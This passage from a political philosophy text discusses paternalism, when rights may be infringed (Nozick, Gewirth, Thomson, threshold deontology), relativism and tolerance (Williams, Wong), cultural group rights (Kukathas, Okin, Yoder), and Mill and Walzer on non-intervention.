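Mill was equally strict about taxes. He accepted a tax on alcohol to raise revenue that the state needed anyway, and thought the state should tax harmful luxuries before other goods. But he held that a tax meant only to discourage drinking differs from prohibition "only in degree", because it prohibits drinking for those who cannot afford the higher price. Conly makes the same comparison but draws the opposite conclusion, asking why a state that may price cigarettes beyond people's means may not simply ban them. Feinberg took a middle position, allowing the state to tax cigarettes to discourage smoking but not to punish smokers.

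Powers and colleagues' argument does not depend on Mill, however, and it is more plausible as a claim about what matters. As with the worshipper and the man who wants to fit into his suit, it is hard to tell the choices that shape a life from those that don't, and a health department that regulates what shops sell cannot make that distinction. It can still exempt those to whom a product means more, such as a church that uses wine.

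Generational tobacco bans are a harder case for the argument than salt in soup. They forbid shops to sell tobacco to anyone born after a certain date, at any age. In 2020, the town of Brookline, Massachusetts, adopted such a ban for everyone born on or after 1 January 2000. Shopkeepers sued, arguing that the state's minimum age of 21 prevented towns from setting a stricter rule and that the ban treated adults unequally. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court rejected both arguments and upheld the ban in March 2024. New Zealand had passed a national version in 2022, but a new government repealed it early in 2024, before the age restriction took effect.

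The Brookline rule penalises the shop, not the smoker. Dworkin called this impure paternalism, because the state restricts one group of people to protect another, and he thought it might need a stronger justification than pure paternalism, since the shopkeeper does not benefit. Mill would have called it an interference with the buyer. A soft paternalist can defend the rule while the buyers are very young or already addicted, but not when a well-informed forty-year-old wants his first cigar, because he is no less competent than a colleague born a day before the cut-off, who may buy cigars freely.

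Powers and colleagues offer a better defence of the ban. For most people, buying cigarettes is not a decision about what kind of life to lead, and a rule that starts with the young takes nothing from adults who already smoke. But even without a presumption of liberty, a ban must do more good than harm. Residents who cannot buy cigarettes in Brookline can buy them in neighbouring Boston, so a town that acts alone may inconvenience its shopkeepers without preventing much smoking.

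## When a right to be left alone may be infringed, 1974 to 2000

Someone who stops a smoker from buying cigarettes weighs the smoker's liberty against the smoker's health. People also interfere with one person to protect others, and that person gains nothing from it. From the 1970s on, American philosophers who believed in strong moral rights disagreed about how much good to others, if any, could justify this second kind of interference.

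### Nozick's side constraints

Robert Nozick gave individual rights an unusually strong role in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he concluded that the only legitimate state is a minimal one, limited to protecting life, liberty, property and contracts.

Nozick held that rights are *side constraints*, which limit what each person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of preventing other rights violations. He rejected a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to have as few rights violated as possible. On that view, a sheriff should frame and hang a stranger if nothing else will stop a mob from killing fifty people. If rights are side constraints, the sheriff may arrest rioters and barricade the streets, but he may not hang the stranger.

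Nozick's reason was that people are separate individuals with their own lives to lead. According to Essential Scholars (2022), he thought a person gives meaning to his life by shaping it to an overall plan, and side constraints protect this capacity. A woman who has a tooth pulled today to avoid worse pain next year gets the benefit herself, but the stranger gets nothing in return for his life. In *Between Utility and Rights* (1979), H. L. A. Hart agreed that neglecting the separateness of persons is the chief defect of utilitarianism, but he doubted that avoiding this defect was enough to found a theory of rights. The fifty people also have plans and only one life each, so Nozick's argument better explains why the stranger's death would be a grave loss than why the sheriff may not prevent fifty such losses.

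T. M. Scanlon looked for a different explanation in *Rights, Goals and Fairness* (1978). He imagined an insurance scheme that guarantees members a heart or kidney if they need one, provided they agree to die as donors if chosen. Joining might improve a person's chances of a long life, and Scanlon did not think it irrational. Yet few people would let others impose such a scheme on them. Someone who joins voluntarily can find out who will make the decisions and what safeguards there are, whereas a general permission to kill one person to save several gives everyone that power over everyone else. People also prefer to hope that they will never need a heart, which Scanlon thought uncomfortably close to "a bias of the lucky against the unlucky". He concluded that mistrust and hope help to explain why the ban on killing appeals to people, but do not adequately justify it.

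In a footnote, Nozick left open whether side constraints are absolute or whether people may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and wrote that he hoped largely to avoid the question. A duty can be a side constraint without being absolute. For example, a rule might forbid telling one lie to prevent two lies by others, but permit telling one to save a life. Arneson argues in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) that Nozick moves illicitly from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons may show that people may not freely use one person for the good of others, but showing that they may never do so takes a further argument.

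### Gewirth's case for an absolute right

In *Are There Any Absolute Rights?* (1981), Alan Gewirth tried to give such an argument for one right. He ruled out writing an exception for disasters into the right, because that would settle the question by definition.

In Gewirth's example, terrorists with nuclear weapons threaten to destroy a large city unless a young lawyer named Abrams publicly tortures his mother to death. Gewirth held that Abrams must refuse, although thousands of people may die. He admitted that their right to life is as important as the mother's, so he had to show that Abrams does not violate their rights by refusing. He found the usual explanations inadequate. Abrams does not intend the deaths, but neither does a manufacturer who knowingly puts a carcinogen in food. Abrams would only be letting people die, but it is also wrong to let a man drown when one could throw him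 a rope.

Gewirth relied instead on what he called the principle of the intervening action. Suppose one person's act or refusal leads to harm only because a second person then causes it, either recklessly or on purpose and with knowledge of the circumstances. The principle holds the second person responsible and not the first. Critics had blamed Martin Luther King for the riots and deaths that followed his civil rights demonstrations, but Gewirth held King's violent opponents responsible. Likewise, only the terrorists would be responsible for destroying the city. Gewirth thought the authorities should still negotiate with them and search for the weapons, and he doubted that people who make such threats would keep their word if Abrams obeyed.

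Gewirth extended the mother's right to all innocent people, who in his view have an absolute right not to be "the intended victims of a homicidal project". The driver of a runaway trolley who must hit either one person or five does not violate this right, because the driver has no such project.

The principle of the intervening action excuses people too easily. In the course notes *Gewirth's absolutism*, Green (2007) imagines that the terrorists only want Abrams to sing on television, and that he refuses because he would feel foolish. The terrorists still choose to drop the bomb, so the principle relieves Abrams of all responsibility, which is hard to believe. According to other notes from Pomona College, the principle would also make Abrams completely responsible if he did torture his mother, as though the threat had made no difference.

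Gewirth could limit the principle to people who refuse to violate a right. But then he would have to explain why only they escape responsibility, and he could not say that the mother's right is absolute without assuming his conclusion. The principle also does not help if the threat is an epidemic that only the mother's death could stop, because nobody's action intervenes. Gewirth would then have to rely on his other argument, that torturing an innocent person to death treats her as if she had no rights or dignity. This is a very strong reason to refuse, but he did not show that no number of deaths could outweigh it.

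### The cabin in the storm

Most rights to be left alone can be overridden much more easily than the right not to be murdered. Feinberg's best-known example comes from his article "Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life" (1978). A sudden blizzard threatens the life of a hiker in the mountains. He finds a locked cabin, breaks a window and shelters inside for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought the hiker was clearly justified but owed the owner compensation. In his view, the hiker had infringed a right the owner still had.

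Gewirth credited the distinction between infringing and violating a right to Judith Jarvis Thomson, who used it in the lecture *Self-Defense and Rights* (1977) and developed it further in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). On her definition, a person infringes a right if he fails to give its holder what the right requires, and he violates it only if he ought not to have done so. The hiker infringes the cabin owner's right without violating it. In Thomson's terms, he also does not *wrong* the owner, because she used that word only for violations.

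Thomson discussed a similar case in which a man's child falls seriously ill and the shortest way to the hospital lies across a neighbour's land. If he can cross a meadow without doing harm, he may do so, though he would do well to tell the neighbour later. If he has to trample plants that the neighbour depends on for a living, he should ask permission if there is time, and otherwise pay for at least some of the damage.

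The neighbour may not stop him, even though the land is the neighbour's. Thomson therefore denied that people may always enforce their rights. In a less serious example, a man who hates his neighbour's pink plastic flamingo attacks it with a sledgehammer. The neighbour has a right that he leave it alone, but if she can stop him only by shooting him in the foot, she must let him smash it and seek a remedy later. Similarly, a cabin owner who was home during the blizzard would not be justified in barring the door.

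A Minnesota court reached a similar conclusion in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910). A crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm, and the waves repeatedly threw it against the dock. The court held that the crew had acted "prudently and advisedly", but that the ship's owner had to pay for the damage. Thomson thought the simplest explanation was that the shipowner had a legal duty to cast off, even though he was right not to.

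She did not think that the person who interferes must always pay for the whole loss. If a man crosses the land to save a stranger's child, perhaps the landowner should share the loss, though the rescuer is not entitled to make others pay the whole cost of his altruism. The owner may also be much better able to afford the loss.

Thomson saw no need for the phrase "prima facie rights", though a reader of Ross might think it describes the rights she had in mind. She thought philosophers had invented the phrase because they assumed that a real right must be absolute. But she invited anyone who liked it to pencil "pf" in front of the word "rights" in her book.

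### How much good an infringement must do

Thomson held that one may infringe a right only if this would be sufficiently better for the people who gain than respecting the right would be for its holder. How much better depends on how stringent the right is, which depends on how bad the infringement would be for the holder. One may kick a man in the shin, bruising him, to save four lives. But a surgeon may not cut up a healthy young man to save five dying patients with his organs. If a man has a rare disease that makes any kick in the shin fatal, his right not to be kicked is as stringent as his right not to be killed.

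A person may infringe a right only if they could not do as much good without infringing anyone's rights, for instance by first asking the right-holder for permission. Third parties' rights matter too, so a kick that saves five people is wrong if it also knocks a bystander off a cliff.

Thomson also believed that small gains to many people cannot add up to a justification. At least one person's gain must be large enough to justify the infringement by itself. She called this the High-Threshold Thesis.

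Suppose a council is considering locking a prayer hall for an evening when only one worshipper wants to use it. She would lose ten units of good, and her right is stringent enough that no one may infringe it for a gain of less than fifty. If the gain were thirty units, adding up gains and losses would permit the council to lock the hall, but Thomson's test would not. These figures are illustrative, and Thomson gave none of this kind.

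| What locking the hall would achieve | Total gain | Largest gain to one person | Adding gains and losses | Thomson's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 neighbours have a slightly quieter evening | 100 | 0.1 | Permitted | Forbidden |
| One neighbour avoids a severe headache | 30 | 30 | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Medics use the hall to save an injured man's life | 500 | 500 | Permitted | Permitted |

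If the council merely added up gains and losses, it could lock the hall in all three cases, since each total exceeds ten. Requiring a total of at least fifty would protect the worshipper from the neighbour with the headache, but not from the thousand neighbours, who gain a hundred units between them. On Thomson's view, the council must ignore the neighbours' total, even if there were a million of them, because a gain of 0.1 units for one neighbour would never justify locking the hall.

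Thomson thought that no benefit to one person could justify killing another, so the thesis implies that saving any number of people cannot justify it either. She suspected that people who hesitate when billions of lives are at stake are thinking that the victim ought to volunteer. But even if he should, others may not force him. Many people ought to give blood, she observed, but nobody may take it from them against their will. The thesis also forbids causing one person pain to spare hundreds of others a similar pain, which many readers will find harder to accept. Thomson knew that some would reject the thesis, so she did not rely on it later in the book. But she pointed out that anyone who rejects it needs another explanation of why one may not kill a person to spare billions of others a minor headache.

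Thomson's measure of stringency works less well when people interfere for the right-holder's own good. She held that what is good or bad for someone is an objective matter, whatever that person thinks. If a transfusion that saves a Jehovah's Witness is good for her, her right to refuse it seems to have little stringency, since the surgeon who infringes it makes her better off. Thomson could reply that it is bad for people to lose control over their own bodies, even if they never find out. But she would have to give that loss great weight to explain why the surgeon must let the patient die.

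### Thresholds

Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, but they can let the amount of harm at stake matter in an emergency. Under *threshold deontology*, a simple rule of this kind, the duty not to infringe a right holds unless infringing it would avert at least a certain amount of harm. This threshold can vary from right to right, and might be one life for breaking into a cabin and a thousand lives for killing an innocent person. According to a review of *On the Ethics of Torture* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff accepts a view of this kind, which the reviewer thinks is not unusual among deontologists.

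The American legal philosopher Larry Alexander objected in "Deontology at the Threshold" (2000) that any particular threshold in such views is arbitrary. If one may kill an innocent person to save a thousand people but not to save 999, there should be a reason for drawing the line there, and the idea that people have rights does not provide one.

Michael Moore, another legal philosopher and a defender of thresholds, had already answered a similar complaint. He pointed out that heaps exist even though nobody can say exactly how many stones make one. In the same way, he argued, saving a whole city justifies torturing one person and preventing the torture of two others does not, even if nobody can say where between them the answer changes. This is a fair reply to the demand for an exact number, but it does not explain why the threshold should be near a thousand rather than near fifty, and it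 does not help an official who has to decide a case between those numbers.

Alexander also argued that thresholds have odd results when the number of people in danger is near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a thousand lives and 999 people are in danger. Nobody may kill an innocent person to save them. But if someone drags one more person into danger, killing the innocent person to save all thousand becomes permissible. Conversely, if a thousand people are in danger and a lifeboat picks up one of them, the killing is no longer permissible, and the other 999 lose their only chance of rescue.

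A defender of threshold deontology could forbid people to rely on an emergency that they have deliberately made worse. That rule handles the case of the person who drags someone into danger, but not the lifeboat case. A better reply is to treat the threshold as the weight of the right. If the right weighs about as much as a thousand lives, then with 999 people in danger the case for killing is almost as strong as the case against it, and one more life can decide the matter. This makes the results near the threshold less surprising. But the right then becomes a very stringent prima facie duty, which makes threshold deontology hard to distinguish from Ross's theory.

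In *Heaven*, an article about whether anything is absolutely wrong, the American legal philosopher Charles Fried treats catastrophe as a separate category of extreme situations in which ordinary judgements, including those of right and wrong, no longer apply. He sets no numerical threshold, but someone still has to decide when a catastrophe has begun. His view also makes it hard to explain why a person who kills an innocent man to save a city should owe anything to the man's family, since that obligation would rest on an ordinary moral judgement.

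### Whether a debt proves that there was a right

Because the hiker owes the cabin owner a debt, Feinberg and Thomson both infer that the owner still had a right to keep the hiker out. They think the hiker would owe nothing if the storm had removed that right.

Specificationists, who build the exceptions into the right itself, reject this inference. On their view, the owner never had a right to keep out people whose lives depend on getting in. They still have to explain why the hiker should pay. One way is to say that the owner has a right that people *either* stay out *or* pay for the damage. In 1959, the legal scholar Robert Keeton had proposed a solution of this kind for the damaged dock. Thomson objected that it makes too much of compensation. A rich tourist who liked the view could break into the cabin, leave a cheque and claim to have respected the owner's right completely.

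Specificationists can answer that only people in serious danger may enter, and that they must pay for the damage. This gives the right result for both the tourist and the hiker. Thomson acknowledged that someone could combine the conditions this way, but replied that treating all rights as absolute was supposed to make the theory simpler. Her reply is reasonable, but it shows only that her explanation is simpler, not that the specificationist one is false.

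Fairness might also explain the debt. The legal scholar Richard Epstein pointed out that if the shipowner had also owned the dock, he would have had to bear the damage himself, and asked why he should be able to pass it on merely because someone else owned the dock. This explanation requires the dock's owner to have a right not to pay for saving another man's ship, without requiring a right that the ship leave during the storm.

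People can also infringe a right without owing anything for it, as the father does when he crosses the meadow without causing harm. Feelings are no more reliable a guide than debts. Thomson thought that people who could not have avoided breaking a promise may deeply regret the harm, but have no reason to feel guilty unless they could have prevented it or fail to make up for it when they can. A careful driver who hits a child may lie awake for years, but this does not show that he did anything he ought not to have done.

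What people should do before they interfere is better evidence that a right is still in force. Thomson imagined a manufacturer who has promised a hundred widgets to each of two companies by Friday but can make only a hundred. He should warn both companies and try to buy a release from one of them. If only the company he ought to supply had a right to the widgets, he would have no reason to buy a release from the other. Similarly, a hiker with a working telephone should call the cabin's owner before breaking the window, because the owner may be able to tell him where the key is. Specificationists can add this call to the conditions under which he may enter, along with taking no more food than he needs and paying for the glass. But one would expect the hiker to owe all of these to an owner who still had a right to keep him out, so Thomson's account explains them together.

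## The practices of other cultures, minorities and nations, 1984 to the present

The hiker and the cabin's owner probably agree that a life matters more than a window, so the hiker could justify his break-in to the owner. People from different cultures may not share enough values to justify their actions to each other in this way. If a council bans long fasts to protect health, and the fasters put worship before health, each side may understand the other perfectly and still disagree. Some people argue that right and wrong are relative to a culture, so the council should leave the fasters alone. Most philosophers reject this inference, though the American philosopher David Wong has tried to repair it.

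### Why relativism alone does not require tolerance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines metaethical relativism as the view that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. "Polygamy is wrong" could then be true relative to one society and false relative to another. This definition includes no claim about how the two societies should treat each other.

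In *Morality* (1972), the British philosopher Bernard Williams attacked an argument he called "vulgar relativism". Its supporters hold that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", and that what is right for a society is whatever helps it to function. They conclude that it is wrong for people in one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another. Williams thought this might be the most absurd view anyone had put forward in moral philosophy. The conclusion applies to everyone, so "wrong" has a non-relative sense in it, which the first premise rules out.

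If the relativist instead uses "wrong" in a relative sense, the conclusion is only that interference is wrong for societies whose own morality condemns it. A society that praises conquest could then invade its neighbours without doing wrong by its own standards, and the relativist recognises no others. A relativist might reply that tolerance is the one moral truth that holds everywhere, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they must show that this is more than an ad hoc manoeuvre.

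People who think moral judgements are true or false for everyone need not be intolerant either. A doctor can be certain that long fasts are wrong and still agree with Mill that she may do no more than argue against them.

Williams also denied that people should suspend judgement when they meet a foreign practice. He recalled that Cortés's soldiers, who were not sensitive men, were horrified by human sacrifice in the Aztec temples. He thought it absurd to dismiss their horror as narrow-minded, because it showed that they regarded the victims as human beings. But their horror did not justify the conquest.

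### Wong's justification principle

Wong accepted that relativism implies nothing about tolerance by itself, but thought it could support tolerance in combination with an ethical principle. In the twelfth chapter of *Moral Relativity* (1984), he proposed what he called the justification principle, which is the first of his argument's four steps:

1. People have a prima facie duty not to interfere with others in ways they could not justify to them, if the others were rational and knew the relevant facts.
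2. Some moral disagreements would remain even if both sides knew all the facts and reasoned perfectly, because the two sides give priority to different values.
3. In a disagreement of this kind, neither side can justify interference to the other by appealing to its own values.
4. Each side therefore has a prima facie duty not to interfere with the other on the basis of those values.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a society that treats free speech as an individual right and another that restricts the press for the good of the community. If the second society's officials restrict the press only because they wrongly believe that free newspapers cause riots, the first society could justify forcing them to stop by pointing out the mistake. But if the officials know the facts and simply put the community first, the first society can offer them no reason for interfering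 that they would have to accept.

The principle depends on what people would accept if they were rational and informed, not on what they accept now, so it does not give everyone a veto. In this respect it resembles Gaus's test for coercive laws.

The duty not to interfere is prima facie, so other parts of a person's morality, such as a duty to protect people from serious harm, can outweigh it. Suppose villagers learn that a neighbouring people is about to sacrifice a prisoner, and that the priests are neither irrational nor mistaken about any fact. If the villagers' morality gives great weight to human life, they may rescue the prisoner even though they could not justify the rescue to the priests. But their inability to justify interfering still counts against it, so they have a reason not to go further and burn down the temple.

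Critics object that the conclusion in favor of tolerance comes entirely from the justification principle, which is already a principle of tolerance. This is partly right, but relativism affects how much the principle forbids. Suppose a council and the fasters disagree about ten practices, and seven of the disagreements rest on mistakes of fact. If reason could settle the other three as well, the principle would let the council interfere in any of the ten where it was right. If it cannot, the principle forbids the council to impose its view on those three.

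But the argument requires only that reason cannot settle some disagreements, and someone can believe that without being a relativist. A Christian may think that God forbids suicide and admit that no argument would convince a rational atheist. If she accepts the justification principle, she has the same duty as Wong's relativist.

It is also uncertain whether a relativist should accept the principle. Wong derived it from Kant, who thought that morality was the same for all rational beings. If relativism is true, the principle binds only people whose morality includes it. Wong thought there might be reasons to accept it that do not depend on Kant. In a thesis from Taiwan, *Rethinking the Relation Between Moral Relativism and Tolerance*, 鍾 (2021) questions whether the principle is universal and finds Wong's later view more promising.

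It is also difficult to decide who must receive the justification. Wong's *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (2023) describes a scene from the film *A Great Wall* (1986) in which a Chinese daughter, who has learned about privacy from her American cousin, objects when her mother opens her letters. The mother is baffled that she should need permission to know what is going on in her daughter's life. A postman who gave the letters only to the daughter could justify this to her but perhaps not to her mother. If he must satisfy the mother, the principle protects the mother's control over a daughter who rejects that control. Similarly, officials who censor newspapers are already interfering with journalists, so the officials' views are not the only ones that matter.

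### Wong's later view

Wong later stopped trying to derive tolerance from relativism and one added principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 2006 that any adequate morality must include a value he called *accommodation*. He reasoned that serious moral disagreement is inevitable and that one function of morality is to help people cooperate, so people need to keep up peaceful, non-coercive relationships with those they disagree with, learn from them and be ready to compromise. This argument avoids the objection that tolerance is only a local value, but it is not an argument from relativism, because it appeals to something every morality needs.

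In his 2023 book, Wong defends the view that more than one morality is true or most justified, but not every morality is. Many of his examples set duties to family and community against personal autonomy and rights. He thinks people who are certain of their own side should first find out what the other side values and why, since others have held opposite intuitions just as firmly. He adds that as people become less confident that they can justify their moral beliefs, this may properly affect how they act on them.

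This later argument weakens the reasons for interfering rather than strengthening the duty not to interfere. A neighbour who is only fairly sure that health matters more than worship has less reason to stop a fast than one who is certain. She should therefore talk to the fasters before she asks the council for a ban. But Wong recognises that people may have to act before they have finished inquiring, and a neighbour who finds a starving child cannot wait.

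### Kukathas and the right to leave

When outsiders leave a community alone, some of its members may remain in the power of others. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks outsiders should usually still not interfere, provided that members are free to leave. In *Moral Relativity*'s terms, a liberal state might never be able to justify its interference to the elders of a strict religious community. *Are there any Cultural Rights?* (Kukathas 1992) defends the community without relying on relativism.

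Kukathas denied that cultural groups have rights as groups. He argued that a community may live by its own rules because its members are free to associate with one another. Most of them grew up in the community and never chose to join it, but Kukathas thought it enough that they accept its authority and are free to leave. He concluded that the wider society has no right to require the community to treat its members as liberals would.

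In 1992 Kukathas held that communities within a liberal society may not enslave or physically coerce their members, and that the freedom to leave is substantial only if people have an open society outside to join. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he compared a good society to a sea with many islands, each under its own authority, and based its toleration on liberty of conscience. One of his examples is Fatima, the Muslim wife of a Malay fisherman, who has never thought of living differently. He regarded her as free even so, provided nobody forces her to act against her conscience.

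### Okin's reply

The American political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* against giving cultural groups special rights without looking at who has power inside them. According to a summary of her argument by Philosophie InDebate, a German philosophy site, the more powerful men in most traditional cultures can determine what counts as the group's beliefs, practices and interests. A state that asks a community about its customs may therefore hear only from the people those customs favour.

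Okin's *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) applies this argument to the right to leave. In many communities, girls get less schooling than boys, marry younger and have less say in whom they marry, and their families teach them that obedience is a virtue. By the time a woman is old enough to leave, she may have children, no income and little idea of how to live elsewhere. The people with the most reason to leave are therefore often the least able to. They also have less influence if they stay, because elders need not bargain with a woman who cannot credibly threaten to leave.

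Okin also thought that leaving is a poor remedy even for a woman who can manage it. She may love her family and believe in her religion but object to one of its rules. To escape that rule by leaving, she must give up everything she values in the community, a choice her brother does not face.

In *Group rights, gender justice, and women's self-help groups*, Kabeer, Narain and colleagues discuss an indigenous community in India and likewise warn against assuming that women can leave or speak up. The self-help groups they write about suggest a remedy that requires no compulsion, since women who save money and meet regularly may gain influence at home without leaving or asking the police to intervene.

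Kukathas (2001), in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, agreed with Okin that feminism and multiculturalism are in tension, because tolerating communities means tolerating some that do not respect women's interests. But he did not think that the right to leave requires the state to make everyone capable of using it. To do that, the state would have to supervise schooling, marriage and property in every community, and it might end up replacing their ways of life with its own. Officials have often treated minorities badly while claiming to improve them.

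Bhikhu Parekh, a British political theorist, gave another reason for caution in *A Varied Moral World*, his reply to Okin. Some Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands freely chose to wear headscarves, partly to reassure conservative parents and partly to show boys at school how they wished to be treated. Outsiders who saw only subordination misread them. Parekh also found it impractical to make minorities reform before receiving group rights, because nobody can measure inequality between the sexes accurately enough to say when they have done so.

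These are good reasons to distrust broad powers of reform, but they do not support Kukathas's claim that the ability to leave is irrelevant. As with Mill's Mormon wives, a woman's staying is little evidence of what she accepts if she does not know that the law lets her leave, or has never learned the language spoken outside. The condition that members be free to leave must therefore include some minimum of knowledge and means.

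The state can provide much of this without interfering with the community. A hostel for women who leave, a telephone line in their own language and a small income for their first year do not prevent, compel or penalise anything the elders do. Criminal penalties are more dangerous, even for the women they are meant to protect. A wife may prefer not to complain if doing so would put her husband in prison and leave her without money. Schooling and a minimum age for marriage do require compulsion, so they need a justification that outweighs the community's claim to run its own affairs.

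### The woman who wants to leave and the child who cannot

In version D of the fasting example, an adult wants to leave the community and the others stop her. Kukathas and Okin would both let the neighbour help her, as would Mill, who tolerated the Mormons only on condition that members could leave.

They would disagree about less direct methods. Suppose the elders unlock the door but warn the woman that nobody will speak to her again if she leaves. Kukathas would say she is free to leave, even though it will hurt her. Mill's test for social pressure supports Kukathas if the others are only choosing whom to spend time with, but not if they have agreed to shun her as a punishment. If the elders also keep her savings and identity papers, they are preventing her from leaving almost as effectively as if they had locked the door. The neighbour may then help her recover them, but has no reason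 to stop anyone else's fast.

Version C is harder, because a child whose parent makes her fast can neither leave nor decide whether to stay. In *Cultural Toleration* (1997), Kukathas accepted that tolerant societies might contain communities that leave children unschooled or deny them conventional medical care. He would presumably also tolerate some dangerous fasts. This is difficult to reconcile with the importance he gives to leaving, since a child who dies of a fast never grows up to leave, and one who suffers brain damage may never be able to. Even someone who thinks adults need no protection beyond the right to leave has reason to stop such a fast.

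Outsiders have much less reason to intervene when a fast is short and harmless. Parents everywhere make their children follow customs they have not chosen, and Okin's argument is mainly about what children will be able to do later. By that standard, keeping a girl out of school for years may matter more than having her fast.

### Amish schooling in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*

The United States Supreme Court considered such a case in 1972. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, who belonged to Amish churches, kept their children, aged fourteen and fifteen, at home after the eighth grade. A county court fined each father five dollars. The state's supreme court reversed the convictions, and the United States Supreme Court upheld that decision.

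The parents did not object to teaching children to read, write and count, but they believed that high school would endanger their own salvation and their children's. It encouraged competition and worldly success at the age when Amish children should be learning farm and household work and preparing to decide about baptism, they believed. They had suggested an arrangement like Pennsylvania's, under which Amish teenagers worked at home and attended a vocational class for a few hours a week, but Wisconsin's education authorities refused.

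In his opinion, Chief Justice Warren Burger treated freedom of religion much as Ross treated a stringent prima facie duty. He wrote that "only those interests of the highest order and those not otherwise served" can outweigh a legitimate claim to practise one's religion. The state argued that schooling prepares people to vote and to support themselves. Burger accepted that these were strong interests, but thought that one or two more years of school would do little to serve them, since the Amish trained their children for work and had long been self-supporting and law-abiding. He limited the ruling to religion, so someone who rejected modern society for philosophical reasons, as Henry David Thoreau did at Walden Pond, would not qualify.

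The state also argued that children who later left the Amish would be badly prepared. Burger called this speculative and answered that habits of hard work and practical skills would keep them from becoming a burden on the public. This does not fully answer the objection, because someone can earn a living and still have few careers to choose from. Justice Byron White gave the objection more weight, noting that some Amish children might want to become physicists, ballet dancers or historians, and he found the case close. He sided with the parents because their children had already completed eight years of school, and said he would have decided otherwise if the parents had refused all schooling.

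Justice William Douglas objected that the Court had asked only what the parents wanted. Frieda Yoder had testified that her own beliefs were against high school, so Douglas agreed with the decision in her father's case. Vernon Yutzy and Barbara Miller had not testified, and he thought the courts should hear from them first. Burger replied that the state had prosecuted the parents for their own conduct, and that nobody had claimed the children wanted to go to school.

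Kukathas's theory supports the parents more firmly than Burger did, since it does not require a community to prove that it is hard-working. Okin's argument supports Douglas and White, because a high-school education makes it easier to leave the community at eighteen. Asking the children would help, though a fifteen-year-old who lives with her parents may not feel able to contradict them in court. A vocational class until sixteen, with some instruction about life outside, would have protected most of what both sides cared about. The state's refusal to allow such a class weakens its claim that only high school would be enough.

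### Mill on fighting for another people's freedom

Governments face similar questions about countries whose people cannot easily leave. Mill's *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859) appeared ten months after *On Liberty*, while the British government was opposing the Suez Canal. Mill held that it is as criminal to start a war for an idea as for territory or revenue, but that a country may sometimes go to war without having been attacked. He wanted a rational test for such cases and thought the hardest were those in which a people has taken up arms for its freedom.

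Mill thought that foreign governments should generally stay out when a people is fighting only its own rulers. In his view, the only reliable test of whether a people is fit for free institutions is whether those who "are willing to brave labour and danger for their liberation" are numerous enough to win. If foreigners win the fight for them, some general or group of conspirators will probably soon take their freedom away. Struggling for freedom also teaches people to value it and to put their country's interest above their own. Mill still allowed foreigners to offer the moral support of their opinion.

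Mill thought such help was sometimes right. He allowed a free country to support rebels abroad if a coalition of despots threatened it, and to insist on a new ruler after defeating a despot who had attacked it. He wrote that these exceptions depend on "considerations paramount to" the reasons for the rule, not on any failure of those reasons. He also accepted that neighbouring powers may end a long civil war and require a fair compromise if neither side can win, or if one side could win only by great cruelty.

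Mill thought the reasons against intervention did not apply to a people fighting a foreign ruler, or a tyrant whom foreign troops keep in power. In this case, he wrote, "the reasons themselves do not exist." Such a people may love freedom and still lose to a much stronger army, so defeat does not show that it is unfit to govern itself. His example was Hungary, whose rebels were likely to defeat Austria in 1849 until Russia sent an army against them. Mill thought Britain would have been right to declare that it would help Hungary if Russia helped Austria. He had drawn the same distinction in 1848 in his exceptions to laisser-faire.

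Mill's test is harder to pass for people whose rulers are well armed. A determined people can lose to its own government's artillery as easily as to a foreign army's, and it is not obvious why defeat shows a lack of love for freedom in the first case but not the second. Mill could answer that a native government needs native soldiers, who might refuse to fire. But soldiers from a favoured region or class may be less likely to refuse, and a ruler with enough money can hire foreigners.

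### The exclusion of "barbarians"

Mill applied these rules only among "civilized" nations, by which he meant chiefly those of Christian Europe. He wrote that barbarians have no rights as a nation except a right to treatment that will fit them to become one as soon as possible. He thought a European government that attacked them could violate universal morality, but not the law of nations.

Mill had worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years, and he defended its 1856 annexation of Oude, a kingdom in northern India. British troops had protected the king from his subjects, so Mill held Britain responsible for the king's misrule. Mill wanted other nations to oppose foreign troops who kept a European tyrant in power, but in Oude he approved of removing the king and keeping the troops. Many people in Oude joined the 1857 revolt against the British, risking danger to remove a foreign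 ruler as the Hungarians had done.

Doyle (2009), in *A Few Words on Mill, Walzer, and Nonintervention*, reports the political theorist Jennifer Pitts's criticism that Mill put nomadic tribes, feudal societies and bureaucratic empires into a single category of barbarism and stressed the moral and intellectual failings of their peoples. Earlier liberals such as Adam Smith had assumed that all peoples share the same capacity for reason and differ in their societies and governments. If Pitts is right, Mill not only misplaced the boundary between barbarism and civilization but also mistook differences between institutions for differences in people's ability to reason.

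In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer dropped the exclusion without giving up the rest of Mill's essay, and applied its test of self-help to all peoples equally.

### Walzer's three exceptions

Walzer (2007), in *Mill's "A Few Words on Non-Intervention"*, writes that he knew Mill's essay from arguments about the Vietnam War. He recalls that American political and military leaders constantly said the freedom of the Vietnamese depended on the Vietnamese themselves, but that opponents of the war took this idea most seriously.

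*Just and Unjust Wars* starts from a presumption against intervention and allows three exceptions, which Walzer (1980), in *The Moral Standing of States*, restates in reply to four critics:

- **National liberation.** If a state contains more than one political community and one of them is in active revolt, foreign powers may help the rebels.
- **Counter-intervention.** If one foreign power has joined a civil war, others may help the opposing side, whatever the merits of either.
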